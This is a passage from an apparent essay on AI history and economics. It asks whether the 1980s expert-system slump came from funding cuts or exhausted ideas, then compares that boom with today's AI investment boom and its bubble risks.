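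The amount of computing used to train learning systems grew about as slowly during the expert-system boom of the 1980s as before and after it. The boom apparently never brought those systems significant funding, so the loss of investment when it ended cannot explain why their computing grew slowly in the 1990s.

### Was the lull self-inflicted?

If a lack of money caused the lull, projects that kept their funding should have continued to improve, but if researchers had run out of ideas, well-funded projects should have stalled before anyone cut them.

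Expert systems fit the second explanation, because extra money would probably not have rescued the approach. They stalled while money was plentiful, and the Fifth Generation project ran for a decade without reaching its goals. Cyc is an even clearer case because it kept going after the bust. Its builders first expected to need ten years. In 1989 they thought they needed another five, and in 1999 about ten more before they had a consumer product.

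Speech recognition fits the first explanation better. DARPA funded it on a large scale from 1984 until well into the 1990s and tested the competing systems every year. Dragon Systems, a small company founded in 1982, survived partly on government research contracts and launched its dictation program for ordinary computers in 1997. By the end of that year, Dragon and IBM had together sold more than 75,000 copies of such software. But this evidence is ambiguous. Schwartz wanted DARPA to back whatever showed the most promise, so speech recognition may have kept its funding because it was improving. According to *ARPA and SCI*, Roland and Shiman conclude more generally that an agency like DARPA can exploit technology that is ready but can rarely make it ready.

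Neural networks are the hardest case to judge. Training AlexNet would have taken one 1998 processor five centuries, so a thousand of them could in principle have done it in six months. At $2,000 each, those processors would have cost $2 million, a small fraction of the Strategic Computing budget. In practice, synchronizing so many machines would have made the work slower and more expensive. The bigger obstacle was the lack of training images, which Fei-Fei Li collected from the web a decade later. More money could perhaps have brought the breakthrough forward by some years, but probably not to the early 1990s.

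The boom may also have harmed research before the bust did. At the 1984 panel Schank, who had started a company himself, complained that more and more people were working on applications and fewer on the hard problems. He said it was easier to join a start-up than to build a university laboratory, and he warned newcomers not to think that a doctorate meant building another expert system. If he was right, the field neglected basic research in the years when it had the most money.

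South Korea's AI funding grew through the American slump. Faster progress there would be good evidence that cuts slowed work elsewhere, but Haigh does not compare the results of Korean and American research.

### Is this boom like the last one?

Senator's paper for the AAAI compares the two booms. The table combines some of its counts with figures from Phillips and the 2026 reports.

| | Expert-system boom | Current boom |
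|---|---|---|
| Companies' spending on AI in a year | About $1 billion (1985) | More than $252 billion (2024) |
| Revenue | About $400 million a year for the whole industry | $10 billion in one quarter for OpenAI alone (2026) |
| Papers at the AAAI conference with the favoured technique in the title | 9 (1982) | 264 (2025) |
| Use | Few systems in regular use | 78 percent of organisations use AI for at least one function |

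Even adjusted for inflation, spending in 2024 was about 85 times that of 1985. Senator sees the same pattern of excitement in both booms and worries that researchers are again claiming too much. He cites an MIT project's finding that 95 percent of companies' trials of generative AI were failing, which recalls the many expert systems that never got past the prototype stage. Both booms also depended on special hardware, but small companies made Lisp machines for a narrow market, while Nvidia, which makes most of today's AI chips, is among the most valuable companies in the world.

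In February 2025 Haigh made a stronger case for a bubble. He argued that investors were acting on faith that ever larger language models would lead to AGI, not on proven savings. To show how little ChatGPT understood, he gave it six versions of a well-known puzzle about a game show with three doors, each with a word or two changed, and it got all six wrong. That test is now weak evidence, because AI has since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. His point about savings holds up better, because few companies can yet show a gain in profit.

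Haigh also argues that investors can lose money on a technology that succeeds. Railways transformed the United States in the nineteenth century, but overexcited European investors paid for too many of them. Cisco, which makes equipment for the internet, was briefly the most valuable company in the world in March 2000. By 2025 it was no longer in the top fifty, although its sales and profits had grown. Today's AI share prices could therefore be a bubble even if AI becomes as important as its makers believe.

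The main argument against a repeat of the 1980s is that customers now pay large sums for AI and use it regularly. It is unclear whether they will pay enough to cover the investment. If all of the $740 billion planned for 2026 went on AI equipment that lasted five years, the companies would need to recover about $150 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion in July. This comparison overstates the shortfall, because part of the spending supports other businesses and the four companies also earn money from AI in their own products. But they plan to keep spending, which will increase the amount they need to recover.

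Senator describes three ways for a boom to end. In "disillusionment", expectations collapse and money disappears, as happened with expert systems. In "realism", the boom deflates slowly while people learn where the technology is useful. In "explosion", the technology transforms the world as its supporters expected. He thinks realism is the most likely and the best outcome, but he was writing before the advances of 2026, which make an explosion easier to imagine.

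Long commitments may make it harder for the investment boom to end gradually. Companies can cancel a research project within months, but a 30-year lease still binds them, as Symbolics found with a much shorter one. Amazon and Microsoft have large profits elsewhere to cover a mistake, while OpenAI, which loses more than it earns, depends on investors' continued confidence. If that confidence failed and budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow only at roughly its pre-2010 pace, and AI progress could slow even if researchers still had plenty of ideas.
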